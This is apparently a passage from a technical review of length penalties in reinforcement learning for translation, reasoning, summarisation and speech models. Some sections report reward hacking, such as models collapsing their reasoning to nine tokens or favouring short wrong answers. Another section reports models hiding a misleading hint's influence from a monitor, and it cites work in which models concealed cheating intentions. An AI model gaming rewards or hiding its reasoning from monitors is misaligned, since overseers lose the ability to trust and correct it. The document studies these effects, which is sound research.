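When ratings cluster near the maximum, as *HOMURA*'s did, raters could instead list what is missing and say whether a viewer would need it. This would be slower, but it would produce a count of omissions instead of an impression. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a test set for metrics, similarly includes a translation as an example of omission only if a person confirms that the missing part changes the meaning.

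Automatic checks can cover more sentences than raters can. An entailment test becomes useful if it also runs from the translation to the source, because "the committee has postponed the vote" does not entail that two members are unwell. Another option is a word alignment program, which links each source word to its counterpart in the translation. Source words without a link may be missing from the translation. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) evaluates this approach against omissions that people had marked in the output of 2024 translation systems. Both checks would also flag some good condensations. A translation that uses "put off" has no exact counterpart for "beschlossen" ("decided"), so a person still has to judge whether the unlinked word matters.

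Every quality score should be reported with output length, and a fair comparison holds length constant. A shortened translation will usually score below an unconstrained one, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether the policy shortened it well. Comparing it with an equally short professional translation, or with the best of many attempts at the same length by the model before reinforcement learning, would show how much of the loss was unavoidable under the time limit. For speech, the comparison should use a transcript of the audio as well as the model's own text.

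## Length penalties in reasoning models

A translation model's quality reward is only as reliable as the metric used to compute it. In mathematics, the quality reward is almost exact because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Even so, models trained with a length penalty have lost accuracy in several experiments, and some have stopped explaining their answers.

Reasoning before the answer takes time and computation. A survey by Zhu and Li (2025), *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, reports that very long reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage shorter reasoning because, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

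*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a problem about two friends who have earned $83 and $91 towards a goal of $200. The original model used 265 tokens because it solved the problem twice, first in its private thinking and again in the solution it presented. After training with a length penalty, it solved the problem once, in 54 tokens.

### Three forms of length penalty

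The simplest form is a token limit. A program cuts each output $y$ off after $L$ tokens and then checks the answer:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(\text{clip}(y, L))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An output that is unfinished at the limit receives no reward, and shortening an output already within the limit does not increase its reward.

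Another form compares each output with the others in its group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a version from the developers of the Kimi language models. It gives output $i$, with $n_i$ tokens, a length score of

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

The shortest output in the group gets a length score of 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. The total reward is the reward for correctness plus this score times a weight. For a wrong answer, a positive length score counts as zero, so the answer gets no bonus for being short.

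The last form applies only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) states a version proposed by Arora and Zanette in 2025:

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the penalty between 0 and $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is at most 1, every correct answer gets a reward above 0, which is the reward for a wrong answer.

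Ling and colleagues' Powered Length Penalty also applies only to correct answers, giving an answer of $n$ tokens a reward of $1 + \alpha/n^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, shortening an answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises the reward more than 300 times as much as shortening one from 10,000 to 9,700. The penalty therefore encourages brevity much more on easy problems, which need few tokens, than on hard ones.

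### Four answers to one problem

Many developers have used a cruder reward that deducts a fixed amount for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested one that deducted 0.005 per token. For four invented answers, the table compares this reward with a 250-token limit, the Kimi reward with a weight of 1, and Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha$ at 0.4.

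| Answer | Tokens | Fixed deduction | Token limit | Relative to group | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Long, correct | 300 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Short, wrong | 40 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, wrong | 200 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |

Under the fixed deduction, the short wrong answer outscores the long correct one. This happens whenever the correct answer is more than 200 tokens longer than the wrong one, because 200 × 0.005 equals the whole reward for being correct. The four rewards average −0.3, so the short wrong answer has a positive advantage and the long correct one has a negative advantage, and training would make the wrong answer more probable.

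The token limit gives the long correct answer the same score as the wrong ones. The Kimi reward scores it higher than the wrong ones here, but would not if the weight were above 2. Under the correct-only reward, no wrong answer, however short, can outscore a correct one.

When the reward penalizes length, training can make a correct answer less probable. Training compares each output's reward with its group's average, and Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, point out that a long correct answer falls below that average when most of the others are correct and shorter. They adjust the advantages so that correct answers always have positive advantages and wrong answers never do.

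GRPO adds a further problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through the length penalty. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller then shrinks both the differences and the standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same and a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one. Ling and colleagues abandoned GRPO because answers shrank very quickly and training optimized length instead of accuracy. They switched to a method that subtracts the average reward of the other outputs but does not divide by the standard deviation.

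Other teams limit when the penalty applies. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) penalises length only on problems the model already solves most often. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues warn that a naive penalty can destabilise training, because a model that writes less also explores less. Their method, Short-RL, penalises length only in correct answers and only once training is stable, and it ignores small differences in length.

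### How accuracy falls

*Selective Latent Thinking* applied its fixed deduction to the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, and accuracy on GSM8K's school-level word problems fell by a third in 50 training steps. The last column estimates the average reward as accuracy minus 0.005 per token.

| Stage | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
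| After 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The reward rose while accuracy fell. Answers averaged only 78 tokens at the start, so few correct answers can have been 200 tokens longer than a wrong one. Accuracy fell mainly because of the size of the per-token penalty. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by 0.245, while the lost accuracy lowered it by only 0.183. This matches the stopping rule in *Not All Tokens Matter*, where a model cuts any text that adds less to the reward through accuracy than the length penalty takes away.

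The same deduction reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder problems. On GSM-Hard, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, a loss of nearly half the correct answers. On MultiArith, an easy set, it fell from 97.8% to 83.9%. The estimated reward on MultiArith also fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, so the model seems to have shortened its answers even where this didn't increase its reward.

Penalizing length only in correct answers did not rule out this kind of loss. Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K with several values of $\alpha$. They tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students. Each cell gives accuracy and average number of tokens.

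| $\alpha$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9%, 139 | 88.5%, 1,362 | 50.7%, 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6%, 133 | 78.9%, 816 | 42.3%, 7,242 |

At a setting of 4, the penalty removed 87% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Between settings of 8 and 10, accuracy on MATH500 fell by almost ten points. Ling and colleagues report an even sharper fall with Arora and Zanette's penalty at 0.4, in both model sizes they tested. That penalty also ignores wrong answers, so protecting correct answers from being outscored is not enough to prevent a sharp fall in accuracy.

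The model may have carried a habit from easy problems to hard ones. At an $\alpha$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the average lengths imply that the expected reward on GSM8K rose from about 1.16 to 1.64. On AIME it would have fallen from about 0.60 to 0.47, but training included no AIME problems to correct this. The dubbing translator that truncated a Hindi sentence without being rewarded for it may have overgeneralised similarly.

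Besides the length penalty, a token limit during training probably also pushed the model toward shorter outputs. The team stopped every output at 2,000 tokens, not far above the model's average on GSM8K. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that models trained with a short limit may learn to produce shorter outputs regardless of the reward. Ling and colleagues report no run with the limit but without the penalty, so the table can't separate the two effects, but it does show that raising $\alpha$ under the same limit eventually reduced accuracy greatly.

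Their headline results for a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model are also too favourable. The row combines the GSM8K and AIME scores of a model trained with $\alpha$ at 5 with the MATH500 score (85.1%) of another trained with $\alpha$ at 2. The first model scored 81.9% on MATH500, slightly below the untrained model's 82.9%.

Two studies found that length penalties can reduce accuracy. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), a fixed penalty per token lowered accuracy from about 0.82 to 0.74, while the paper's own method, which compares outputs within a group, kept accuracy at about 0.82 and cut outputs from roughly 9,000 tokens to 4,000. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

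Some developers guard against a collapse in output length without having reported one. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a length reward adapted from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). They capped the bonus for short correct answers "to prevent initial length collapse". Outputs grew longer as the reward rose, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 72.3 to 74.0.

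Wen and colleagues report no run without the cap, so its effect is unknown. Their choice of problems may have helped as much. They kept only problems that a smaller model solved between 25% and 62.5% of the time, which should have produced fewer groups in which every answer was correct and rewards differed only by length.

### The argument that optimisation is to blame

In *DLER*, an NVIDIA study, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy falls because of poor optimisation, not because the length penalty is too simple. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 models with only a 4,000-token limit as the penalty, and made three changes to GRPO.

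The team's first change was to have GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. Ordinary GRPO estimates the standard deviation from only 16 outputs, and cutting outputs off makes their rewards noisy. On AIME 2024, accuracy kept falling with ordinary GRPO, but with the new calculation it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher than GRPO at a similar length.

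The second change loosens GRPO's cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The cap had mostly applied to improbable words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The third change replaces problems on which all 16 outputs earn the same reward. Early in training, all outputs on nearly half of the problems earned no reward because they were too long or wrong. Later, all outputs on about 40% of the problems earned the full reward.

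| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average tokens, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 55.40 | 93.60 | 7,747 |
| With DLER | 55.62 | 94.21 | 2,405 |
| With DLER and tighter limits on easy problems | 53.90 | 94.17 | 2,167 |
| Nemotron, 8 billion parameters | 66.40 | 95.40 | 5,996 |
| With DLER | 63.54 | 95.00 | 2,735 |
| With DLER, weights partly merged back | 66.66 | 95.20 | 3,237 |

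DLER shortened the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model by 69% and those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 77%. Both were more accurate than the earlier shortened models used for comparison. The larger model's average time to answer an AIME question fell from 93 seconds to 24.

The comparison of standard deviations is the strongest evidence for the team's argument. The penalty was the same in both runs, so the difference in accuracy came from the optimisation. Ling and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in a different way when they gave up GRPO. Bian, Zhang and colleagues' *ExpThink* (2026) also drops the division by the standard deviation. It shortened outputs by up to 77% and improved accuracy, but it changed the penalty too, so the results don't show which change helped.

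The ablations are less informative about DLER's other two changes. The team added them one after the other, so the results don't show what either would do alone. The explanation for the third change is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues think easy problems taught the model to write too little, but when every output in a group earns full marks, every output has an advantage of zero, so the group can't directly favour short ones. More likely, such groups left fewer useful problems in each batch.

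Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four different length penalties, each with their improved optimisation. Each penalty led to a different balance between accuracy and length, and none beat another on both. They conclude that the choice of penalty matters less than the optimisation. This holds for the penalties they tried, but it can't be true of every penalty. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, the estimated reward rose as accuracy fell, and a better optimiser would presumably have raised the reward further through short, wrong answers.

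*DLER* compares its models with the same models before reinforcement learning, so it could also miss accuracy gains lost by shortening responses. Training on competition problems can raise accuracy by itself. When Tan, Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on the same set of problems without a length penalty, its AIME 2024 score rose from 49.6 to 55.0. The model they trained to give shorter responses reached only 52.7. DLER's model barely improved on AIME, so it may have missed a similar gain. A run with the same optimisation and a much higher token limit would show whether it did.

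Even with good optimisation, the Nemotron model lost almost 3 points on AIME, the hardest test. Liu and colleagues blame the public training problems, which they consider too easy for a strong model. They recovered the loss by starting again from the original model and applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaled to 70% of their size. The resulting model's answers were 18% longer than before the repair.

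In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), a version trained with hard truncation became unstable and quickly lost accuracy on AIME. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that optimisation matters, but it also means that a simple token limit isn't safe by default.

### Reasoning that shrank to nine tokens

A model can stop reasoning even when training doesn't reward brevity. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. They wanted it to explain its predictions so that researchers could judge them.

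The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for using markers to set off the reasoning and the answer, regardless of what was between them. After more than 20,000 training steps, the outputs suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, enough for the markers and the prediction, and stayed there, and the reward returned to its earlier level.

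The reward contained no length term, so this isn't length exploitation in the strict sense. But the team cut outputs off at 3,600 tokens, and an output that reaches this limit before giving its prediction loses reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* describes such a cap as an implicit length penalty. The cap could have made very long outputs start to shrink, although it wouldn't explain why they shrank to nine tokens instead of a few hundred.

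Dropping the reasoning did not make the predictions worse. The model scored 72.73%, compared with 71.35% for a version that kept its reasoning. A model trained with ordinary supervised learning on the correct labels, with no reasoning, scored 77.10%. The reasoning was unnecessary for someone who wants only a prediction, but without it the output was no use to researchers who want to know why one idea should beat another.

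The team then penalised outputs shorter than 600 characters. This made the outputs longer again, but the model repeated three or four sentences before its prediction instead of giving an explanation. Training first on examples of reasoning worked better. One version then kept its explanations coherent throughout. Another, which used a different variant of GRPO, became superficial and sometimes preferred an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

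*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related case in which models were rewarded for the logarithm of the probability they gave to a correct long answer after reasoning. The reasoning largely disappeared, again without a length penalty. The study suggests that longer reasoning may have earned less reward early in training, which would have pushed the models to write less. Preparing the models with examples stabilised reasoning length, but accuracy was no better than with supervised training.

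### Does shorter reasoning still explain the answer?

When only the answer matters, cutting reasoning steps that don't affect it is condensation. Ling and colleagues found that their trained model kept its separate thinking block in only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K and 162 of 500 on MATH500, but in all 30 on AIME. An answer without the block can still include an explanation, as in the example about the two friends, where the answer showed both steps of the calculation.

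People also read a model's reasoning to predict what it will do or to catch improper influences on it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested both uses in October 2026. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, each under five length controls, for 15 trained settings in all. The controls were a token limit, the Kimi reward and three target lengths stated in the prompt.

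To test prediction, the team showed other language models a question and the trained model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. They did this with and without the reasoning. The measure of faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If the reasoning raises it from 70% to 79%, faithfulness is 9/30, or 30%.

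Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Target lengths cut Olmo3-7B's reasoning by around 70%, and its faithfulness fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But the Kimi reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%, so brief reasoning can be just as informative.

Missing text explains only part of the decline. The trained models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, so no explanation could reliably predict their answers. Across the settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency but only 0.46 with changes in length. Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

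The explanations also got somewhat worse. When the change in the question led the model to change its answer, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the reasoning became less helpful to the predictors in 10 of the 15 settings, by 3 to 8 points.

The second test added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Another model read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The judging model's score (higher is better) fell by 0.1 or less in most settings. With the shortest target, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

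In that setting, Qwen3-8B often gave the suggested answer and argued for it on clinical grounds without mentioning the hint. The monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the hint in 40% of these responses, compared with 6% before training. This resembles omission in translation, where the text reads fluently but leaves out something the reader needs. Qwen3-4B more often still mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached independently.

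Absolute reasoning length predicted these failures poorly. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with a token limit, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. The proportion of reasoning that training had removed predicted the failures better. In a separate test of flattery, which measured whether reasoning reveals a user's influence, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, perhaps because stating that an answer reflects the user's views takes only a sentence.

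These comparisons use each model before training as the baseline, so some of the changes could come from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from length pressure. A control trained on the same problems and rewarded only for correctness would separate the two effects.

### What a checkable answer protects

A correct-only penalty rewards brevity only in answers that have passed a check. Ouyang and colleagues' quality threshold for live translation works similarly but is a weaker safeguard, because a translation can omit a clause and still pass, whereas a wrong number in a mathematics answer fails.

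The check in mathematics, however, covers much less of the output than a quality metric does in translation. Listeners need the whole translation, and the metric is at least meant to score all of it. An answer check covers only the last few tokens and leaves out the working, much as a quality reward computed from text leaves out how a translator speaks. Training therefore preserves the working only as far as it helps the model reach the answer.

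The obvious remedy, rewarding the explanation directly, carries its own risk. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating taught models to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat. It may be safer to measure explanations after training and choose a weaker length penalty if they have deteriorated.

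## Length rewards in summarisation, sentence compression and speech synthesis

A summariser has to leave things out, so length exploitation in a summary means dropping the main points, or stopping early instead of choosing what to keep. In speech synthesis the words are given in advance, so a system rewarded for shorter speech can only talk faster, shorten its pauses or skip words. A program can measure each of these.

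### Summaries under a word limit

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles without example summaries. A program blanks out 15 keywords in the article, and a second model predicts them with the summary as input. The coverage score is the share it predicts correctly minus the share it predicts correctly without the summary. The reward is the sum of a fluency score and five times the coverage score.

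The reward does not include length. Generation stops at a limit, such as 10 or 24 words, so the model gains nothing by writing less than the limit allows and usually gains by writing more. Headlines of about 10 words had an average coverage of 0.14, compared with 0.39 for human-written summaries of about 46 words. By the end of training, the model with a 10-word limit averaged 9.7 words.

The shortcuts that the team found came from the model trying to earn reward within a tight length limit. It repeated itself, hit the limit mid-sentence, or filled a stock frame, "X talks with Y about the Z", with names from the article. The team deducted 2 from the reward if a summary repeated a three-word sequence, lacked an end marker, or had the same word in the same position as more than half of the last 100 summaries. This deduction is large, since one finished model's average scores add up to only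 about 2.6. In the finished models, 2% of summaries still repeated themselves, 5% were unfinished and 2.5% followed a frame.

These rules don't check whether a summary is true. The first author read 200 summaries without knowing which system had produced each, and found inaccurate information in 24%, compared with 11% for an older system that mostly copied passages. One summary said that British couples were choosing religious weddings, when the article said such services had fallen out of favour. The coverage score is poorly suited to catching such errors, because the right keywords appear in both versions.

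### A target length inside the reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, did include length in the reward, because early summaries ran to as much as five times the target. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to summarise several documents at once. A larger model lists the topics of each document and of the summary, and a topic reward measures how well the lists match. The length reward is

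$$R = e^{-|n - n^{*}|/n^{*}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the summary and $n^{*}$ the target number. A summary half as long as the target earns 0.61, one twice as long earns 0.37, and one five times as long earns 0.02. An output can't fall short by more than 100%, so even an empty summary earns 0.37. The formula looks symmetrical but is much more lenient at the short end, which leaves the topic reward to discourage cutting.

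Every reinforcement learning run included this length reward, so the study compares different content rewards under the same length pressure. On news articles, the original model's summaries scored 0.513 for topic coverage. Training with the topic reward raised this to 0.540, while training with a general model of human preferences lowered it to 0.492. On scientific papers, both rewards raised coverage, the topic reward more so. The test favours the topic reward because that reward optimises almost the same thing as the test measures, but the results still suggest that a general preference model is a less dependable safeguard for content.

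Two of the researchers read 200 summaries to look for reward hacking and found no excessive repetition of topic words. They were looking for padding, so the result is weak evidence about omissions. They had also considered an entailment-based metric, but it sometimes rated human-written summaries below outputs that mostly copied the source's first paragraph. Like Makinae and colleagues' entailment test, the metric probably missed omissions.

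### Summaries for a machine to read

At LinkedIn, a small language model ranks job advertisements against a user's search, and long job descriptions slow it down. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained another model to shorten the descriptions with the reward

$$r = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{sum}} \,\|\, p_{\text{raw}}) - w\left(\frac{\text{len}_{\text{sum}}}{\text{len}_{\text{raw}}}\right)^2$$

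The divergence here measures how much the ranker's yes-or-no judgement of the job changes when it is given the summary instead of the full description. It is not a KL penalty on the policy. Content counts only if removing it would change that judgement, so the reward is unusually close to what the designers want.

Squaring the length ratio also weakens the incentive to cut as the description gets shorter. Shortening a description from 100% to 90% of its original length gains 0.19$w$, but shortening it from 10% to 0% gains only 0.01$w$.

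| Treatment of the description | Length removed | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for a summary | 52% | −2.5% |
| Prompt asking for key phrases | 61% | −1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | over 90% | about −2% |
| No description at all | 100% | −9% |

The trained model removed far more text than the prompted ones for a similar loss. The whole description is worth 9% to the ranker (last row), so the 2% loss that Behdin and colleagues describe as minimal is more than a fifth of the description's value. Quality dropped sharply once compression exceeded 93 to 95%, because the summaries lost information that the ranker needed.

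With the length penalty alone, an empty summary would earn the highest reward, and the last row shows what would be lost. This follows from the formula, not from a training run.

### Keeping the first few words

Sentence compression offers the closest parallel to a truncated translation. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim, 2022) trains a model to mark each token of a sentence as keep or delete. The reward is the average of scores for fluency, similarity to the source, and length. The length score follows a bell curve centred on the target length, with a standard deviation of 40% of that length. For a target of 11 tokens, an output of eight still gets 79% of the maximum length score.

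When the researchers sampled only one or a few compressions of each sentence during training, the model tended to settle on simple behaviour, such as keeping the first tokens up to the target length and deleting the rest, even though two of the three scores measured quality. They got better results by sampling 100 compressions per sentence and training only on the one with the highest reward, which made good compressions easier to find. This supports the earlier argument that training can't reinforce a compression the model never produces. The finished model still favoured words from the start of the sentence.

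The start of a news sentence often carries the main point, so truncation works to some extent. On one test set, the first eight words scored 21.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, while the trained model scored 29.1.

The researchers also built a procedure that searched directly for high-scoring compressions of a fixed length, using the same fluency and similarity scores. It reached higher rewards than the trained model but did worse on several test sets. The researchers suggest several reasons, including a mismatch between the rewards and the evaluation metrics.

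A later experiment shows that rewarding a model for deleting some words can lead it to delete others. To stop the model from keeping unnecessary dates, the team added a reward for leaving out words such as "Thursday" and "yesterday". When the model shortened "The burrito chain said on Tuesday that comparable sales fell 26.1% last month", it removed "last month" as well as "on Tuesday". The reward targeted mentions of days, not months, and readers need "last month" to know which period the figure covers.

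### Simplification without a content reward

Text simplification should make a passage easier to read while keeping its content. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and salience to get the reward, so a very low score on one can't be offset by the others. Salience measures how well the output helps to fill blanks in the original. A "brevity guardrail" sets the reward to zero if the output is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original.

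The team removed each score in turn. In the published example, the model trained without salience turned a report about a rover's 3,000 days on Mars into one that mentioned neither the 3,000 days nor Mars by name. The team concludes that such a model learns to remove facts, but the averages do not support this as a general result:

| Training | Length relative to original | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
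| All scores | 0.85 | 0.636 |
| Without salience | 1.01 | 0.701 |
| Without fluency | 1.02 | 0.901 |

The model trained without salience had higher coverage than the full model, probably because its outputs were longer. The model trained without fluency had the highest coverage, but it produced fragments such as "The space agency has. a stunning new panorama". The added full stops improve the readability score by shortening the sentences. They leave the keywords in place, so a coverage score, which can detect missing content, does not detect that the text reads badly.

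The team also asked people to answer questions about original and simplified articles, retrying until every answer was right. Readers of the full model's versions took 18% less time than readers of the originals and needed about as many attempts. This is better evidence than an automatic score that the simplified articles kept useful content. But the team excluded submissions with ten or more repeat attempts as guesswork, and some of these might have come from readers whose text lacked an answer.

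*The Summary Loop*, *Keep it Simple*, and the studies by Gholipour Ghalandari et al. and Li, Xu et al. report no run with a length reward alone, and LinkedIn's reward combines length with ranking. We can infer from theory that ByteDance's result would carry over to these tasks, but these experiments do not show it.

### Speaking a fixed text

In speech synthesis, a speech recogniser can transcribe the audio and a program can compare the transcript with the text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text. If a synthesiser stopped the 15-word sentence about the committee after "Friday", five words would be missing and the error rate would be 33%. Every word of the text should be spoken, so any omission can be counted as an error, whereas a translation metric has to account for whether a missing phrase mattered.

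The word error rate misses other shortcuts, however:

| Shortcut | Duration | Word error rate | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster speech | Falls | Little change until the recogniser mishears | Syllables per second, excluding silence |
| Missing pauses | Falls | Little change | Length and position of pauses |
| Skipped words | Falls | Rises | Count of missing words |
| Slower speech | Rises | May fall | Syllables per second, excluding silence |

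Ratings of naturalness can reveal rushed or monotonous delivery, but a listener who can't see the text may not notice a phrase skipped without an audible break. Total duration isn't enough to distinguish the first three shortcuts, and ByteDance's experiment had the same difficulty separating shorter text from faster delivery.

The best-documented distortion of pace in these systems is towards slower speech. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, report that synthesisers trained for recognition accuracy tend to slow down, because a recogniser understands slow speech better. They added a reward based on the median duration of the versions produced from the same text:

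$$R_i = -\left|\frac{n_i - n_{\text{median}}}{n_{\text{median}}}\right|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of audio tokens in version $i$. If the median version lasts five seconds, a version that lasts four or six seconds loses 0.2. The reward discourages unusually slow or fast versions but doesn't specify a normal pace, so if all the versions slowed down together, the median would move with them and none would lose reward.

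| Rewards | Word error rate, Chinese | Word error rate, English | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.64 | 70.87 |
| Recognition accuracy | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.73 | 69.97 |
| Accuracy and duration | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.37 | 70.41 |
| Accuracy, duration and variety | 3.41 | 5.58 | 77.11 | 70.05 |

Adding the duration reward slightly improved both measures, so it evidently did not make the model skip many words. Gao and colleagues say it also kept speech from slowing down, but they publish no durations or speaking rates. They prefer the last version, which listeners rated best, although it had more errors than the version before it. They give no figures for these ratings. They also do not separate missing words from other synthesis errors, though they do so in their speech recognition tests.

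Speech with a low error rate can also be poorly delivered. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), GRPO training with a reward based on character errors and the probability of the audio tokens gave the lowest error rate, but the speech was nearly monotone and listeners disliked it. The reward did not measure intonation, and favouring probable audio may have discouraged variety. Adding a reward for similarity to the target speaker led the model to produce overlong outputs that failed to stop.

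Newer systems reward some of these neglected qualities directly. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines scores for content accuracy, duration, variety and prosody. The duration score discourages extreme lengths, and the prosody score includes the timing of pauses. The first phase of its reinforcement learning leaves out dialects and requests for a particular speaking style, because the basic reward can't score them. *M5-TTS* (2026) gives a pause reward half the weight of speaker similarity, with separate limits for ordinary gaps and pauses at punctuation. It also traces character errors to the part of the audio where they occur, so a mispronounced word doesn't lower the advantage of the whole sentence. A skipped word has no audio of its own, so any penalty for it would have to apply to the sounds around it.

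Other systems use reinforcement learning to choose a duration without rewarding any particular one. In *DMOSpeech 2* (2025), the policy selects the total length of the speech, a separate model produces audio of that length, and the reward depends on word errors and speaker similarity. A length too short for the text should raise the error rate, so the reward does not favour brevity in itself.

*EmphTTS* (2026) trains a duration predictor in a similar way but adds a reward for emphasising the right words. Slow speech might make emphasis easier to hear, so the paper includes a control that speaks at 0.9 times the normal speed without the trained predictor. A similar control would help in studies of duration rewards. Researchers could speed up the original model's audio to match the length of the trained model's, then compare the two for naturalness and errors.

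Gao and colleagues report no run with the duration reward alone, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* and *M5-TTS* present their duration and pause rewards as parts of larger combinations. We can again only infer how a synthesiser would respond if it were rewarded only for shorter speech. It might mostly speak faster, since skipping words would mean departing from the text it has learned to follow.

### When the reward favours longer output

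A system that names emotions in video clips shows the opposite distortion to ByteDance's duration reward, which gave no credit for content and reduced it. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for matching the emotion words people had assigned to each clip. The score treats synonyms as one answer, so repeating an idea carries no penalty, while each additional word may match another correct label. The reward gave no credit for brevity, and the model learned to produce long lists of emotions.

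The team multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever the model named more emotions than the human labels contained. They tried three versions of the penalty, where $n$ is the number of words in the output and $m$ is the number in the labels. The table gives the multiplier for a clip with three correct labels.

| Words named | $1/(n-m+1)$ | $m/n$ | $\log m/\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
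| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Because the penalty multiplies the accuracy score, a short list of wrong emotions still gets no reward. Length penalties that apply only to correct answers in reasoning models work similarly. In the logarithmic version, if a clip has only one correct label, $\log m$ is zero and naming a second emotion removes the entire reward. This version is therefore not the loosest for every clip, although the team describes it as the loosest.

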